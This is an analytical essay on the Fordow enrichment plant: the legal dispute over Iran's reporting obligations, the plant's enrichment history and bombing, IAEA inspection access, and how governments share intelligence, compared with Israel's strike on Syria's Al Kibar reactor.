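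The IAEA held that Iran could not suspend the modified rule on its own. Article 39 of the safeguards agreement allows the two sides to change the Subsidiary Arrangements "by agreement", and nothing in it lets a state suspend part of them alone. Acton (2009), in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility*, defended this view on the day of the announcement. Iran had argued that its parliament never ratified the modified rule. Acton replied that parliament had not ratified the original arrangements either, so if ratification were necessary, Iran could not rely on their 180-day rule. He added that Iran regularly accepted changes to the arrangements without a vote.

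Daniel Joyner, an American professor of international law, made a more radical case for Iran in *The Qom Enrichment Facility* (2010), arguing that neither version of Code 3.1 was legally binding. Whether a document is a treaty depends on what the parties intended. By its own terms, the safeguards agreement needs domestic approval to take effect, as does any amendment, but officials can change the Subsidiary Arrangements without it. Joyner inferred that Iran had understood the arrangements as guidelines. Its only binding duty would then be in Article 42, which requires design information "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters a new facility. No material had entered Fordow by September 2009, so on this reading Iran was not late.

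Joyner's argument has two weak points. First, Article 42 also provides that the Subsidiary Arrangements will set the time limits for new facilities, so the treaty itself gives the deadline in those arrangements legal weight. Second, even without a fixed deadline, it is hard to argue that Iran reported "as early as possible", because by its own account it had begun construction about two years before it wrote. Joyner acknowledged that outsiders could not settle the question conclusively because the arrangements and the letters were not public.

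The date on which Iran decided to build the plant matters under some of these views and not under others.

| View | Decision before 29 March 2007 | Decision in the second half of 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA and Acton: modified Code 3.1 still applied | Breach | Breach |
| Iran: the 180-day rule applied again from 29 March 2007 | Breach | No breach |
| Joyner: neither version was binding | No breach | No breach |

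Iran said the site was an existing military shelter, which its atomic energy organization received in the second half of 2007. The IAEA had satellite images showing construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Several member states alleged that design work on the enrichment plant had started in 2006. The images proved that there was construction at Fordow, but not that it was for an enrichment plant.

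Porter pointed to the American intelligence estimate of November 2007, which judged that Iran had probably not restarted covert enrichment work by the middle of that year. This was a fair objection to officials who claimed in 2009 to know that construction had begun before March 2007, but it is weak evidence about what Iran had done, since the analysts may have missed the construction.

The archive now supports an earlier date, because it indicates that Iran planned the tunnels for enrichment from the start. Iran might reply that the first project ended in 2003 and that it made a new decision in 2007. But if work on the first project continued after February 2003, Iran should still have reported it under the rule it had just accepted.

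The IAEA concluded in November 2009 that even if Iran had decided to build Fordow only in the second half of 2007, its silence until September 2009 was "inconsistent with its obligations". This is the better legal view, because a rule meant to give inspectors early warning would be of little use if a state could drop it unilaterally just before starting a plant it wanted to hide.

### The Security Council's separate demand

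Iran had also broken an obligation that did not depend on Code 3.1. Since 2006 the Security Council had required it to suspend all enrichment-related activities, and building an enrichment plant was plainly one. This requirement applied whether the plant was civilian or military, and whether or not Iran reported it on time. Even Joyner accepted that Iran was violating the Council's resolutions.

The Security Council's resolutions made the breach easy to prove, but they made Natanz unlawful as well as Fordow. Iran rejected the Council's demand to stop enriching uranium and had been doing so openly at Natanz while inspectors watched. To show that Iran had also deceived the inspectors, the three governments needed the rule on reporting.

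## What did inspection and negotiation achieve at Fordow?

On 1 October 2009, six days after the three leaders exposed Fordow, Iranian negotiators met the five permanent members of the Security Council and Germany in Geneva and agreed to admit inspectors. An IAEA team inspected the plant on 26 and 27 October. The inspectors compared the halls with the design information Iran had just supplied, took photographs and samples, and found that the building matched what Iran had declared. The pipes and mountings for the centrifuges were already in place.

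Over the next fifteen years and eight months, Fordow became Iran's main source of uranium enriched to 60 percent, although it enriched nothing for almost four years of that period. Inspectors could report what Iran was doing there, but they had no power to stop it. Work there was stopped first by an agreement between Iran and other governments, and later by bombing.

### The unfinished plant, 2009 to 2011

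The Geneva talks also produced a plan to remove most of the uranium that could have supplied Fordow. Iran would send about 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride abroad and receive fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. That would have left Iran about 560 kilograms, less than half of what Fordow would have needed for one bomb. Iran's leaders objected to the terms, and the plan collapsed. In February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to 20 percent at Natanz, saying it had to make the reactor fuel itself.

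On 27 November 2009 the IAEA's Board urged Iran to stop building Fordow, explain when and why it had designed the plant, and confirm that it had no other undeclared sites. The resolution passed 25 to 3 with six abstentions, and Russia and China voted in favor. Two days later Iran announced that it would build ten more enrichment plants. The Security Council added sanctions in June 2010, but work at Fordow continued.

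### Sanctions and 20 percent enrichment, 2011 to 2013

Iran installed the first centrifuges at Fordow in 2011, using its first-generation model, the IR-1, in cascades of 174. That June it said it would move its production of 20 percent enriched uranium there from Natanz, and the plant started up in December. By 2013 Fordow held about 2,700 centrifuges in 16 cascades, but only four of the cascades, with 696 centrifuges, were enriching uranium.

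Other governments worried more about the twelve idle cascades than about those four. Enriching 20 percent uranium into enough material for a bomb takes about 290 SWU. At the rates per machine used earlier, the whole plant could have done that work in six to ten weeks if it had about 220 kilograms of 20 percent uranium hexafluoride. In September 2012, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that Iran must not be allowed to accumulate that much. Iran never quite did, because it kept converting part of the material into oxide for reactor fuel.

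Sanctions became much harsher in the same period. The United States penalized foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank, and the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil in July 2012. Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to roughly 1.1 million in 2013, but Iran still filled Fordow with centrifuges.

Sanctions probably helped bring Iran to a deal, but two other changes came at about the same time. American envoys meeting Iranians secretly in Oman signaled that the United States could accept some enrichment in Iran, which it had long refused to do. In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on ending the dispute. It is hard to say how much each contributed.

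### The interim deal and the 2015 deal

The interim deal of November 2013 took effect on 20 January 2014. Iran stopped enriching above 5 percent, left the twelve idle cascades off, and let inspectors visit Fordow daily. The four working cascades kept enriching uranium to up to 5 percent for another two years.

In 2012 the six powers had demanded that Iran shut the plant. Iran refused to close a site that it had built to survive an attack, and the negotiators settled for taking the uranium out of it. Under the deal of July 2015, which took effect in January 2016, Iran accepted these terms for Fordow for 15 years:

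- It would not enrich uranium, do enrichment research or keep any nuclear material there.
- It would keep no more than 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges, in six cascades in one wing. Two cascades would make stable isotopes for medicine and industry, without uranium, and four would stand idle.
- It would move the other centrifuges to storage under IAEA monitoring.
- Inspectors could visit every day if they asked to.

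Critics objected that Iran kept both the tunnels and some working centrifuges. The tunnels were the bigger problem, because Iran could put better centrifuges in them later. The 1,044 centrifuges it kept could each do about 0.9 SWU a year, or about 940 SWU in total. At that rate, making enough enriched uranium for one bomb would have taken a year and a half even starting from 3.67 percent uranium, and nearly six years starting from natural uranium.

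### The return to enrichment, 2019 to 2025

President Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018. Iran kept to the deal's limits for a year and then abandoned them in steps. In November 2019, as one of those steps, it brought a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride into Fordow and was enriching there within days. Russia's nuclear fuel company, which was helping to convert two of the cascades there to produce isotopes, suspended its work because uranium enrichment and isotope production could not share a hall.

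In January 2021, after assassins killed the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Iran's parliament ordered more enrichment, Iran began enriching uranium to 20 percent in the six cascades. In November 2022 it began enriching to 60 percent at Fordow in two cascades of IR-6s, a newer centrifuge model that does roughly five times the work of an IR-1. In 2024 it installed eight more IR-6 cascades in the other wing. Fordow then held about 2,770 centrifuges, nearly the same number as in 2013, but more than 1,700 of them were IR-6s. If all the centrifuges had run, the plant's capacity would have been between 9,000 and 10,000 SWU a year, compared with 2,000 to 3,000 in the original design.

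Criticism from the IAEA's Board did not slow the plant down, and several of these steps came soon after a Board resolution critical of Iran. The 60 percent work began five days after the resolution of November 2022, and Iran announced the eight new cascades within days of another in June 2024. On 12 June 2025, the day the Board found Iran in non-compliance, Iran wrote that it would replace the remaining IR-1s at Fordow with IR-6s, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran may have wanted to expand anyway and used the resolutions as an occasion to do so.

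The IAEA estimated that in the four weeks before the bombing, Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent grew by 32.3 kilograms, while its stock of 20 percent uranium, the starting material, shrank by 90.4 kilograms. By the agency's measure, about 42 kilograms of 60 percent uranium is enough for a bomb, so Iran was adding one bomb's worth roughly every five weeks, most of it at Fordow.

Israel attacked the site on 13 June 2025 but could not reach the halls. On 22 June six American B-2 bombers dropped twelve bombs there, each weighing more than 13 tonnes and designed to penetrate deep into rock before exploding. The IAEA judged from satellite images that the plant had suffered very significant damage, and in September Grossi said that almost all the sensitive equipment had been destroyed. A leaked early American assessment estimated with low confidence that the strikes had set back Iran's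 nuclear program by only months. No inspector has been inside the plant since the bombing to check the damage.

### How long the plant made no enriched uranium

| Period | Length | Centrifuges installed | Highest enrichment | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2009 – Dec 2011 | 2 years 2 months | None until 2011 | None | Plant unfinished |
| Dec 2011 – Jan 2014 | 2 years 1 month | Up to about 2,700 | 20% | No agreed limit |
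| Jan 2014 – Jan 2016 | 2 years | About 2,700 | 5% | Interim deal |
| Jan 2016 – Nov 2019 | 3 years 10 months | 1,044 | None | 2015 deal |
| Nov 2019 – June 2025 | 5 years 7 months | 1,044, later about 2,770 | 5%, then 20%, then 60% | Iran abandoned the limits |
| June 2025 – Nov 2026 | 1 year 5 months | Unknown | None known | Bomb damage |

Fordow produced nothing for about seven years and five months of the 17 years since the first inspection. The 2015 deal accounts for a little over half of that time. For the last 18 months of the halt under the deal, the United States had already left it, and Iran was waiting to see whether European governments could make up for the trade it had lost.

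The first two years had little to do with diplomacy, since Iran had planned to open the plant in 2011 and did. The evidence for the most recent period is partly Iran's own word. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iranian officials have said they stopped enriching because of the damage at Natanz and Fordow. The IAEA cannot verify this.

### What inspectors could see

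Inspectors at an enrichment plant use the usual cameras, seals and scales. They also walk the cascade halls to check that the pipes run as the state has declared, and they take particle samples, which show how highly the plant has enriched uranium, even if it did so only briefly.

In January 2023, inspectors found surprises at Fordow both by walking through the site and by taking samples. On an unannounced visit, they found that Iran had changed how the two IR-6 cascades enriching uranium to 60 percent were connected, without telling the IAEA. Cascades can work side by side, or one can feed the other to reach a higher enrichment level, so the change affected how quickly Iran could enrich further. Iran said an inspector had misunderstood the arrangement, but the IAEA publicly criticized Iran for not declaring the change.

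Samples from the same month contained particles enriched to 83.7 percent, close to weapons grade. Iran blamed fluctuations during the start of 60 percent production. This was plausible, because enrichment in a small cascade can briefly overshoot when operators change the flow. A few particles also do not show that anyone collected uranium enriched to that level. The IAEA found no stock above 60 percent, and later said that Iran's explanation was not inconsistent with its own information and that it had no further questions. Iran also accepted more frequent inspections at Fordow.

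Inspectors would probably have noticed if Iran had started making weapons-grade uranium at Fordow, but by 2025 they might not have noticed soon enough. Turning uranium enriched to 60 percent into material for one bomb takes about 60 SWU. The two IR-6 cascades could have done that in about two weeks, and the whole plant in two or three days, not counting the time to rearrange the pipes.

The IAEA had also lost some of its ability to monitor Iran's nuclear work outside the enrichment plants. In February 2021 Iran stopped implementing the additional monitoring measures it had accepted in 2015, and in June 2022 it had the cameras and other equipment for those measures removed. The IAEA said it had permanently lost track of how many centrifuges and key centrifuge parts Iran had made. Inspectors still visited Fordow regularly and could count the centrifuges there, but not any that Iran might have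 stored elsewhere.

### What access could not do

Inspectors' access to Fordow did not give anyone the power to make Iran close it. A safeguards agreement doesn't limit the level of enrichment, so when Iran enriched uranium to 60 percent, the inspectors' job was to verify the amount. The Security Council's order to stop enriching had lapsed when the 2015 deal took effect.

Inspectors learned little about the plant's origin. They asked for the original design documents and for interviews with the designers, and Iran answered that its safeguards agreement did not require it to provide them. Between 2009 and 2012 Iran also revised the plant's declared purpose several times, from enriching uranium to 5 percent, then to research, and then to enriching to 20 percent, which raised more questions for the agency. The documents that now point to a weapons purpose came from the archive Israel seized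 in 2018.

Iranian officials came to see the inspectors themselves as a danger. In September 2012 the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, Fereydoun Abbasi, told an IAEA conference that explosives had cut the power lines to Fordow on 17 August, and that inspectors had asked for an unannounced visit the next day. He suggested the two events were connected but offered no proof. Inspectors who heard of a power failure at an enrichment plant would have good reason to ask for a visit even if they had no part in causing it.

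### The loss of access

Inspectors last entered Fordow on 10 June 2025, when it was producing uranium enriched to 5, 20 and 60 percent. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing began and withdrew its staff by the end of June. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In Cairo that September, IAEA head Rafael Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on a procedure for resuming inspections, and inspectors returned to many undamaged sites. On 20 November, the day the IAEA's Board passed another resolution, Iran declared the agreement terminated.

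A second attempt failed the following summer. On 17 June 2026, during the new war, Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum on a final settlement. The settlement was to include diluting Iran's enriched uranium in place under IAEA supervision. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, according to a Persian text of the IAEA's November report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak.

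News reports conflict on whether this war damaged Fordow again. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) lists Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan among the sites struck again since 28 February. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), which covers events to early June, supports this only for Natanz, where the entrance buildings of the underground plant were damaged. It also records attacks on the Bushehr power plant's site and severe damage to a heavy water plant at Khondab, but no new attack on Fordow. Iran had reported the attacks at Natanz, Bushehr and Khondab and had no obvious reason to leave Fordow out. There is therefore no good evidence that American and Israeli forces hit Fordow again, at least up to early June.

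The IAEA has had to rely on satellites instead of inspectors, and satellite images show little of a plant inside a mountain. Early in 2026 the agency saw activity at Fordow but could not tell what it was for, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. In October Grossi told the Security Council that the agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild any damaged facility. Both can be true, because people may have gone to Fordow to inspect the damage, seal entrances or recover material.

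### The missing uranium and the plant at Isfahan

Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent are the most urgent problem. The figure is an estimate for 13 June 2025, but inspectors had physically verified 432.9 kilograms of it. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they have not seen it for seventeen months. In November 2025 the IAEA still believed that the enriched uranium had not left the sites at Isfahan, Fordow and Natanz, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*. Much of the 60 percent material was probably in tunnels at Isfahan, where satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic near the entrance early in 2026. Some of it may be buried at Fordow.

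Isfahan also has an enrichment plant that no inspector has seen. Iran told the IAEA about it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Iran has since said that the plant was attacked. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnel complex, but the IAEA does not know its exact location or whether it contains uranium. In February 2026 the IAEA offered to examine the design papers in Tehran instead of at the site, without success. By contrast, inspectors entered Fordow in 2009 five weeks after Iran's first letter about it.

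The Board's report to the Security Council in September 2026 was based mainly on the unexplained uranium traces at other sites, not on anything at Fordow. The four Western sponsors said they were meeting the Board's duty under the Statute and still hoped Iran would cooperate. In AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the move "an exercise in futility", given the Russian and Chinese vetoes. The Board's majority holds that the older resolutions forbidding Iran to enrich have been back in force since September 2025, when Britain, France and Germany had them restored. Iran, Russia and China disagree.

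Iran says it has not abandoned its safeguards obligations but cannot carry them out under attack. In a letter of 3 November 2026, it cited Trump's public threats to bomb its nuclear facilities again. Twelve days later a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and the IAEA meets Iran's conditions. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, he suspected that the request for inspections was meant to find out how well the American weapons had worked. Even if that is not the IAEA's reason for asking, the United States and Israel would learn from an inspector's report on Fordow whether any targets remained there.

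## Why is intelligence about a secret site hard to share?

The details that make evidence convincing to an outsider can also show the accused state how spies obtained it. A photograph taken inside a reactor hall narrows the suspects to the few people who had a copy. People who see their telephone call quoted know to stop using that line. Even a blurred satellite picture shows that someone is watching a particular hillside. Israel and the United States had known for about a year that Syria was building a reactor at Al Kibar before the IAEA received the evidence, and Western governments watched Fordow for even longer before they briefed the agency.

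A government that reveals what it knows may also lose its chance to act. The other state can empty the building, move the equipment, or declare the site and finish it under inspection, as Israel feared Syria would.

In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this the disclosure dilemma. A government faces it only if it gains when others learn of the violation (an "incrimination benefit") and suffers when others change their behavior in response (an "adaptation cost"). If the violator already knows who is watching, or cannot afford to move its site, publication does the government little harm and there is no dilemma.

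Disclosing intelligence can do serious harm. After President Kennedy published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, the director of the CIA concluded that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection. In the 1990s, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, and the perpetrators then dug up the graves and scattered the evidence. Carnegie and Carson write that in 1978 American officials knew Pakistan had misled them about its secret nuclear weapons program. The officials recognized that publicity would help other countries act against Pakistan, but they kept the information to themselves.

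### Why a censored version convinces few people

A government can remove the sensitive details and publish only its conclusions, a practice intelligence officers call scrubbing. This often fails because others need those details to check the claim. The accusing government usually also has an interest in the outcome, so a listener who sees no evidence may reasonably suspect manipulation.

Governments can instead share the full evidence with close allies. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand exchange intelligence through the Five Eyes partnership, which Byman (2025) credits with better collection and analysis. But the countries a government trusts with raw intelligence are rarely the ones it most needs to persuade. Carnegie and Carson give the example of the IAEA's Board, where the United States might trust Britain and Australia with its evidence but also need the votes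 of Ghana and Estonia.

### An organization that can keep secrets

Carnegie and Carson propose that governments give the evidence to an international organization that can protect it. The organization receives the details in confidence, checks them, and publishes its conclusions without revealing the source. It needs secure storage, strict rules on which staff may see the material, and a reputation for neutral technical judgment. By Carnegie and Carson's count, almost half of international organizations have some procedure for confidential information.

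The protection does not have to be perfect. One official told Carnegie and Carson that members of his organization expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems. The members used them anyway, because the systems still kept the information from everyone else. A government will share intelligence if it expects the benefit to exceed the remaining risk.

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) tests the argument on nuclear weapons. It combines new data on intelligence that governments had given to the IAEA with statistics on all known cases of nuclear proliferation. As the agency became better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The book adds interviews with officials and archival research.

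The first result, on sharing, fits the theory well, but the dataset can include only secret disclosures that later became known. If officials became more open about what they had shared, the data could show an increase in sharing even if the actual amount stayed the same.

The second result is harder to interpret. The IAEA used more outside intelligence after 1991, but it was also starting to take environmental samples and buy satellite images, and governments were negotiating the Additional Protocol. Any of these changes could have discouraged states from building secret plants. The number of suspected facilities also falls when states hide them better.

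Al Kibar exposes a gap in the proposal. The IAEA could already receive secret evidence in 2007, but Israel and the United States gave it none before the strike. They feared that the agency would question Syria, as its job required. A confidentiality system can keep a photograph secret, but the owner of a building will know that someone has found it once inspectors ask to visit.

The theory fits Fordow better. Iran had already admitted the plant's existence in its letter of 21 September 2009. The three governments therefore gave away much less by briefing the IAEA three days later than they would have a month earlier, though they still protected their sources.

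Governments also keep quiet for reasons other than protecting sources. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, an earlier article by Carnegie and Carson, argues that publicity can weaken a rule by showing how many states break it and by making each violation look more threatening. The American government stayed silent after the strike on Al Kibar mainly to avoid a war, and it would still have had that reason if it could have shared the intelligence with a secure organization.

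An organization that depends on secret tips also gives power to the states that supply them. Carnegie and Carson warn that governments can choose when to share tips, and so influence which countries come under scrutiny. If a government reports a rival's secret plant but not an ally's, inspectors may investigate only the rival, even if they judge every tip fairly.

### What inspectors, governments and the public were shown

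Inspectors need leads, such as a location, a description of the equipment and the names of suppliers. Other governments need enough evidence to justify a vote or a sanction. The public can't see classified evidence or test samples, so it needs evidence it can judge for itself or a finding from an institution it trusts.

| Audience | Al Kibar | Fordow |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 24 April 2008, seven months after the strike: American intelligence on the reactor | 24 September 2009: a joint American, British and French briefing on the plant, its suppliers and Iran's intentions |
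| Other governments | Spring 2007: Israel shows the United States its photographs. After the strike: Israel briefs Egypt, Jordan and Russia | 23 September: Obama tells Medvedev. By 25 September: Russia, China and Germany are studying the intelligence. From 25 September: American embassies inform other governments |
| The public | 24 April 2008: a narrated video with selected photographs and a computer model | 25 September: spoken statements about the plant's location, size and purpose |

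The amount of detail shared about Fordow depended on the audience. The IAEA received what an American official called an extraordinarily detailed briefing, because inspectors would have to investigate both the plant and the workshops that supplied it. According to the White House, American officials then went through the intelligence with the Russians on the evening of 24 September.

Most other governments received only a spoken summary. The U.S. State Department's *Existence of a Covert Uranium Enrichment Facility in Iran* (2009), a cable to every American embassy, gave diplomats a list of points to make but no permission to leave a copy. An earlier version of the cable had let them hand over a written text, so the department told any embassy that had already done so to ask the host government for discretion. The points included the number of centrifuges but no evidence for it.

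The public saw much more of the evidence on Al Kibar. By April 2008 the reactor was gone and nobody could inspect it, so photographs had to provide much of the evidence that a visit would have. The photographs had also become less sensitive, because Syria had no project left to move. U.S. officials still protected the source. In the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor*, a reporter asked whether another country had taken the pictures, and one official would say only that "we acquired the photos".

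The administration had told 22 senior members of Congress about the reactor in September and October 2007, but this did not satisfy the others. The Washington Times (2008) reports that leading members complained of a "veil of secrecy" when the administration finally briefed more of Congress.

### How the IAEA checks information from governments

The agency tests the intelligence that governments give it. When ElBaradei received the American evidence on Syria, he promised to "investigate the veracity of the information", according to VOA. His staff can check such material for internal contradictions, compare it with satellite images, trade records and the suspected state's declarations, and ask whether separate sources agree. For its November 2011 report on Iran's suspected weapons work, the agency drew on information from more than ten member states and checked whether the technical content,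 the people and organizations named, and the dates were consistent.

Hibbs (2012) explains in *Intel Inside* that a state may degrade a photograph before sharing it, to hide how good its cameras are, and that this also makes the photograph harder to authenticate. The IAEA can ask the owner of a public database how it obtained a figure, but an intelligence service is unlikely to answer the same question.

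Inspected states reasonably object that they cannot defend themselves against evidence they are not allowed to see. In May 2008 the IAEA acknowledged that governments had shown it some documents on alleged Iranian weapons work without letting it keep them, so it could not give Iran copies. A state that sees only part of a document cannot test the paper, correct a translation or explain the context. But if the agency hands over the whole document, the state may be able to work out who leaked it.

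Russia and Iran also objected on political grounds. The agency called its approach "information-driven" safeguards, and Russian diplomats began calling it "intelligence-driven". According to Hibbs, they wanted to know how Russia could be sure that bad information would not give the United States an excuse to interfere in countries friendly to Russia. Ali Asghar Soltanieh, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, said Western countries wanted to use the agency to enter the "national security domain" of developing countries.

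Leaks strengthened these objections. In November 2012 the Associated Press published an Iranian document with calculations of a nuclear weapon's explosive yield. Officials from a country critical of Iran had leaked it to support their case against Iran's nuclear program. Hibbs thought the IAEA had probably already seen the document and debated whether it was genuine. Outsiders knew too little about it to draw any conclusion, but it still produced alarming headlines.

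Inspectors can best answer the objection by using secret evidence only as a lead and then collecting their own. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) describes how intelligence services are better at finding the first signs of a secret site, while inspectors have the legitimacy to visit it and settle the question. The accused state can then respond to a sample or a measurement without seeing the original tip.

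FDD's *Politics vs. Protocol* (2019) describes the half-ton of files that Israel seized in Tehran. The IAEA could not base a finding on these documents because a government hostile to Iran had stolen and selected them. Inspectors later took their own samples at undeclared sites in Iran and found the unexplained uranium that led to the Board's finding in June 2025. But sampling works only if the state admits inspectors and some trace of the activity remains.

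### How Iraq raised the standard of proof

In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, tried to persuade the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction. He played intercepted conversations and showed satellite photographs, which put American sources at some risk, but his case was still wrong. Detailed evidence is easier to check than a bare conclusion, but people can still misread it with confidence.

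The IAEA judged the evidence on Iraq more accurately. In March 2003, ElBaradei reported that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons program and that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq less than two weeks later. Hibbs notes that ElBaradei and the agency won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2005 partly for this judgment. The episode showed that the agency could assess intelligence well, but that a powerful government could ignore its findings.

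After Iraq, the allies waited to accuse Iran over Fordow until their case was hard to dismiss. A British official compared the wait to staking out a building until all the evidence was in, according to Deccan Herald's *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site*.

They probably had other reasons to wait besides Iraq. The National's *US sees nuclear revelations from Iran as source of leverage* also describes the growing intelligence file as a way to win over wary allies and to test whether Iran was telling the truth. A government with those aims might have held its evidence back even if the claims about Iraq had been correct.

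A higher standard of proof also takes longer to meet. At Fordow, the allies had time to wait because the plant was more than a year from opening when they became confident of its purpose. At Al Kibar, the photographs arrived only months before the reactor might start.

### Do several intelligence services convince more than one?

If one intelligence service has lost credibility, others can check its conclusions. How much this helps depends on whether they have separate evidence. Suppose a doubtful government sees a 20 percent chance that a tunnel contains an enrichment plant. Suppose also that a service is four times as likely to report a plant if there is one as if there is not. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by four:

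| Reports received | Odds | Chance that there is a plant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Three, from independent sources | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Three, all relying on the same spy | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The numbers are invented, but Iraq is a real example of the last row's problem. Powell told the Security Council that four sources had described Iraq's mobile biological weapons laboratories. The most important was a defector, code-named Curveball, whose reports had come through German intelligence. He had made the story up, and American military intelligence had already labeled one of the other three a fabricator, so counting four sources made the claim look much stronger than it was.

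The three governments that exposed Fordow were partly independent of one another, since they had disagreed about the site for years. France's support may have carried extra weight with skeptics because France had opposed the invasion of Iraq. But their intelligence services gave the IAEA a single agreed presentation. This made the message clearer and also made it harder for outsiders to tell which findings rested on separate evidence and which on a shared report.

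The joint announcement was not a fair test of whether announcing intelligence jointly restores trust, because Iran had already admitted that it was building the plant and inspectors visited within five weeks. When Russia and China voted for the Board's resolution in November 2009, they no longer had to rely on Western intelligence for the plant's existence. Four days after the announcement, the news agency Inter Press Service published Gareth Porter's doubts about Iran's motives and the American account of events, which agreement among three allies had not removed. Russia also remained suspicious of Western intelligence, and it protested when the IAEA published its report on Iran's suspected weapons work two years later.

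Agreement between intelligence services also tells an outsider more if the services are willing to disagree in public. In June 2025 Netanyahu justified Israel's attack by saying that Iran could produce a nuclear weapon within a year, or within months. *The Intelligence Behind the Strike*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, points out that this conflicted with the view that American intelligence agencies and most independent experts had held until then. Israel and the United States were close allies and shared a great deal of intelligence, but they still disagreed about how close Iran was to a bomb.

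## Which response worked better?

Israel's strike stopped Syria from getting a working reactor, which exposure might not have done. Exposing Fordow gave other governments more than fifteen years of information about the plant and led to an almost four-year halt in enrichment there. Bombing the unfinished tunnels in 2009 would probably have achieved less. Each response seems to have suited its target better than the other would have, so these two cases cannot show whether bombing or inspection generally works better.

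| Test | Al Kibar | Fordow |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | No reactor in 19 years | No enrichment for about six of the 15 years and eight months before the 2025 bombing |
| What outsiders knew afterwards | Very little about related sites until 2024, or about the fuel until 2026 | Regular inspections until June 2025, none since |
| Proof accepted by others | Board finding after almost four years, by 17 votes to 6 | Inspectors inside within five weeks; Board resolution after two months, by 25 to 3 |
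| Risk of war | High at the time, but Syria did not retaliate | Low in 2009, but Israel and the United States bombed the plant in 2025 |
| Likely lesson for other states | Do not depend on one visible building | A buried plant is worth something in negotiations, but inspection does not protect it |

The strike did better only on delay, but that was the test Israel cared about most. The risk of war is hard to judge from what happened. Israeli planners had feared that Syrian retaliation would kill thousands. Syria did not retaliate, but that does not show that the danger was small.

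### The case for each response

Syria never rebuilt the reactor, and Islamic State fighters later held the area until 2017. If the reactor had been running, they might have captured highly radioactive fuel containing enough plutonium for at least one bomb. The National Interest had argued in 2013, before Islamic State arrived, that Israel had removed the danger of radicals capturing a Syrian reactor.

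Islamic State could hardly have extracted the plutonium, but it could have used the fuel to contaminate a town. That is a good reason to have stopped the reactor, but it doesn't show that Israel had to bomb it. If Syria had abandoned the reactor under pressure and left no fuel in it, the site would have been just as useless to Islamic State as a bombed one.

The best objection to the strike is that it left the 73 tonnes of uranium unseen by inspectors for nineteen years. Arab News, which got the date of the inspectors' visit wrong, says the uranium was stored in Deir ez-Zor, the same province as the reactor, where Islamic State held territory.

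If Site 99 is the store, Israel knew about it more than a year and a half before Syria told the IAEA. Ynet's *73 tons of uranium revealed at secret nuclear site in Syria* reports that, according to Israeli officials, Israeli forces bombed the site's entrances soon after Assad fell in late 2024 to keep people out.

Syria could not make a bomb from natural uranium without a reactor, so the delay was real despite the objection. But in 2008 nobody outside Syria could be sure that Al Kibar was its only secret reactor. Outsiders got answers because Syria's government changed. Shafaq News' *Syria ends 15-year IAEA safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that the new government handed over design information and nuclear inventories that the IAEA had sought since 2011.

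The case for exposing Fordow is that it let inspectors count the centrifuges, measure enrichment and report changes, and let negotiators get the uranium out of the plant without loss of life. Russia and China supported the first Board resolution, and would have been very unlikely to do so after an attack.

The best objection to the negotiated halt at Fordow is that the plant survived. By 2025 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, and its capacity was at least three times that of the original design. Defenders of the 2015 deal can correctly answer that enrichment resumed only after the United States had left the deal, but the risk that a government will leave is a weakness of negotiated halts.

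### Why the cases are not a fair test

Al Kibar was a single building above ground, and Syria had needed North Korean help to build it. The political scientists Fuhrmann and Kreps argued in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012) that Syria and Iraq had been easier targets than Iran would be, because each had concentrated its facilities in one place and relied on foreign suppliers. Iran had spread its plants out, might have others that nobody knew about, and had enough trained people to rebuild quickly.

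Inspectors have since confirmed that Syria's program also used other sites, so Fuhrmann and Kreps overstated how concentrated it was. But their argument still holds, because Syria had only one reactor and the fuel was useless without it. Fuhrmann calls such a facility a chokepoint in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

Iran could enrich uranium without Fordow because it made its own centrifuges, could install them in another tunnel, and already had thousands running at Natanz. The Washington Institute, an American research organization, counts more than half a dozen sites with key nuclear installations in Iran, some underground. It expects part of Iran's capability to survive even a long bombing campaign.

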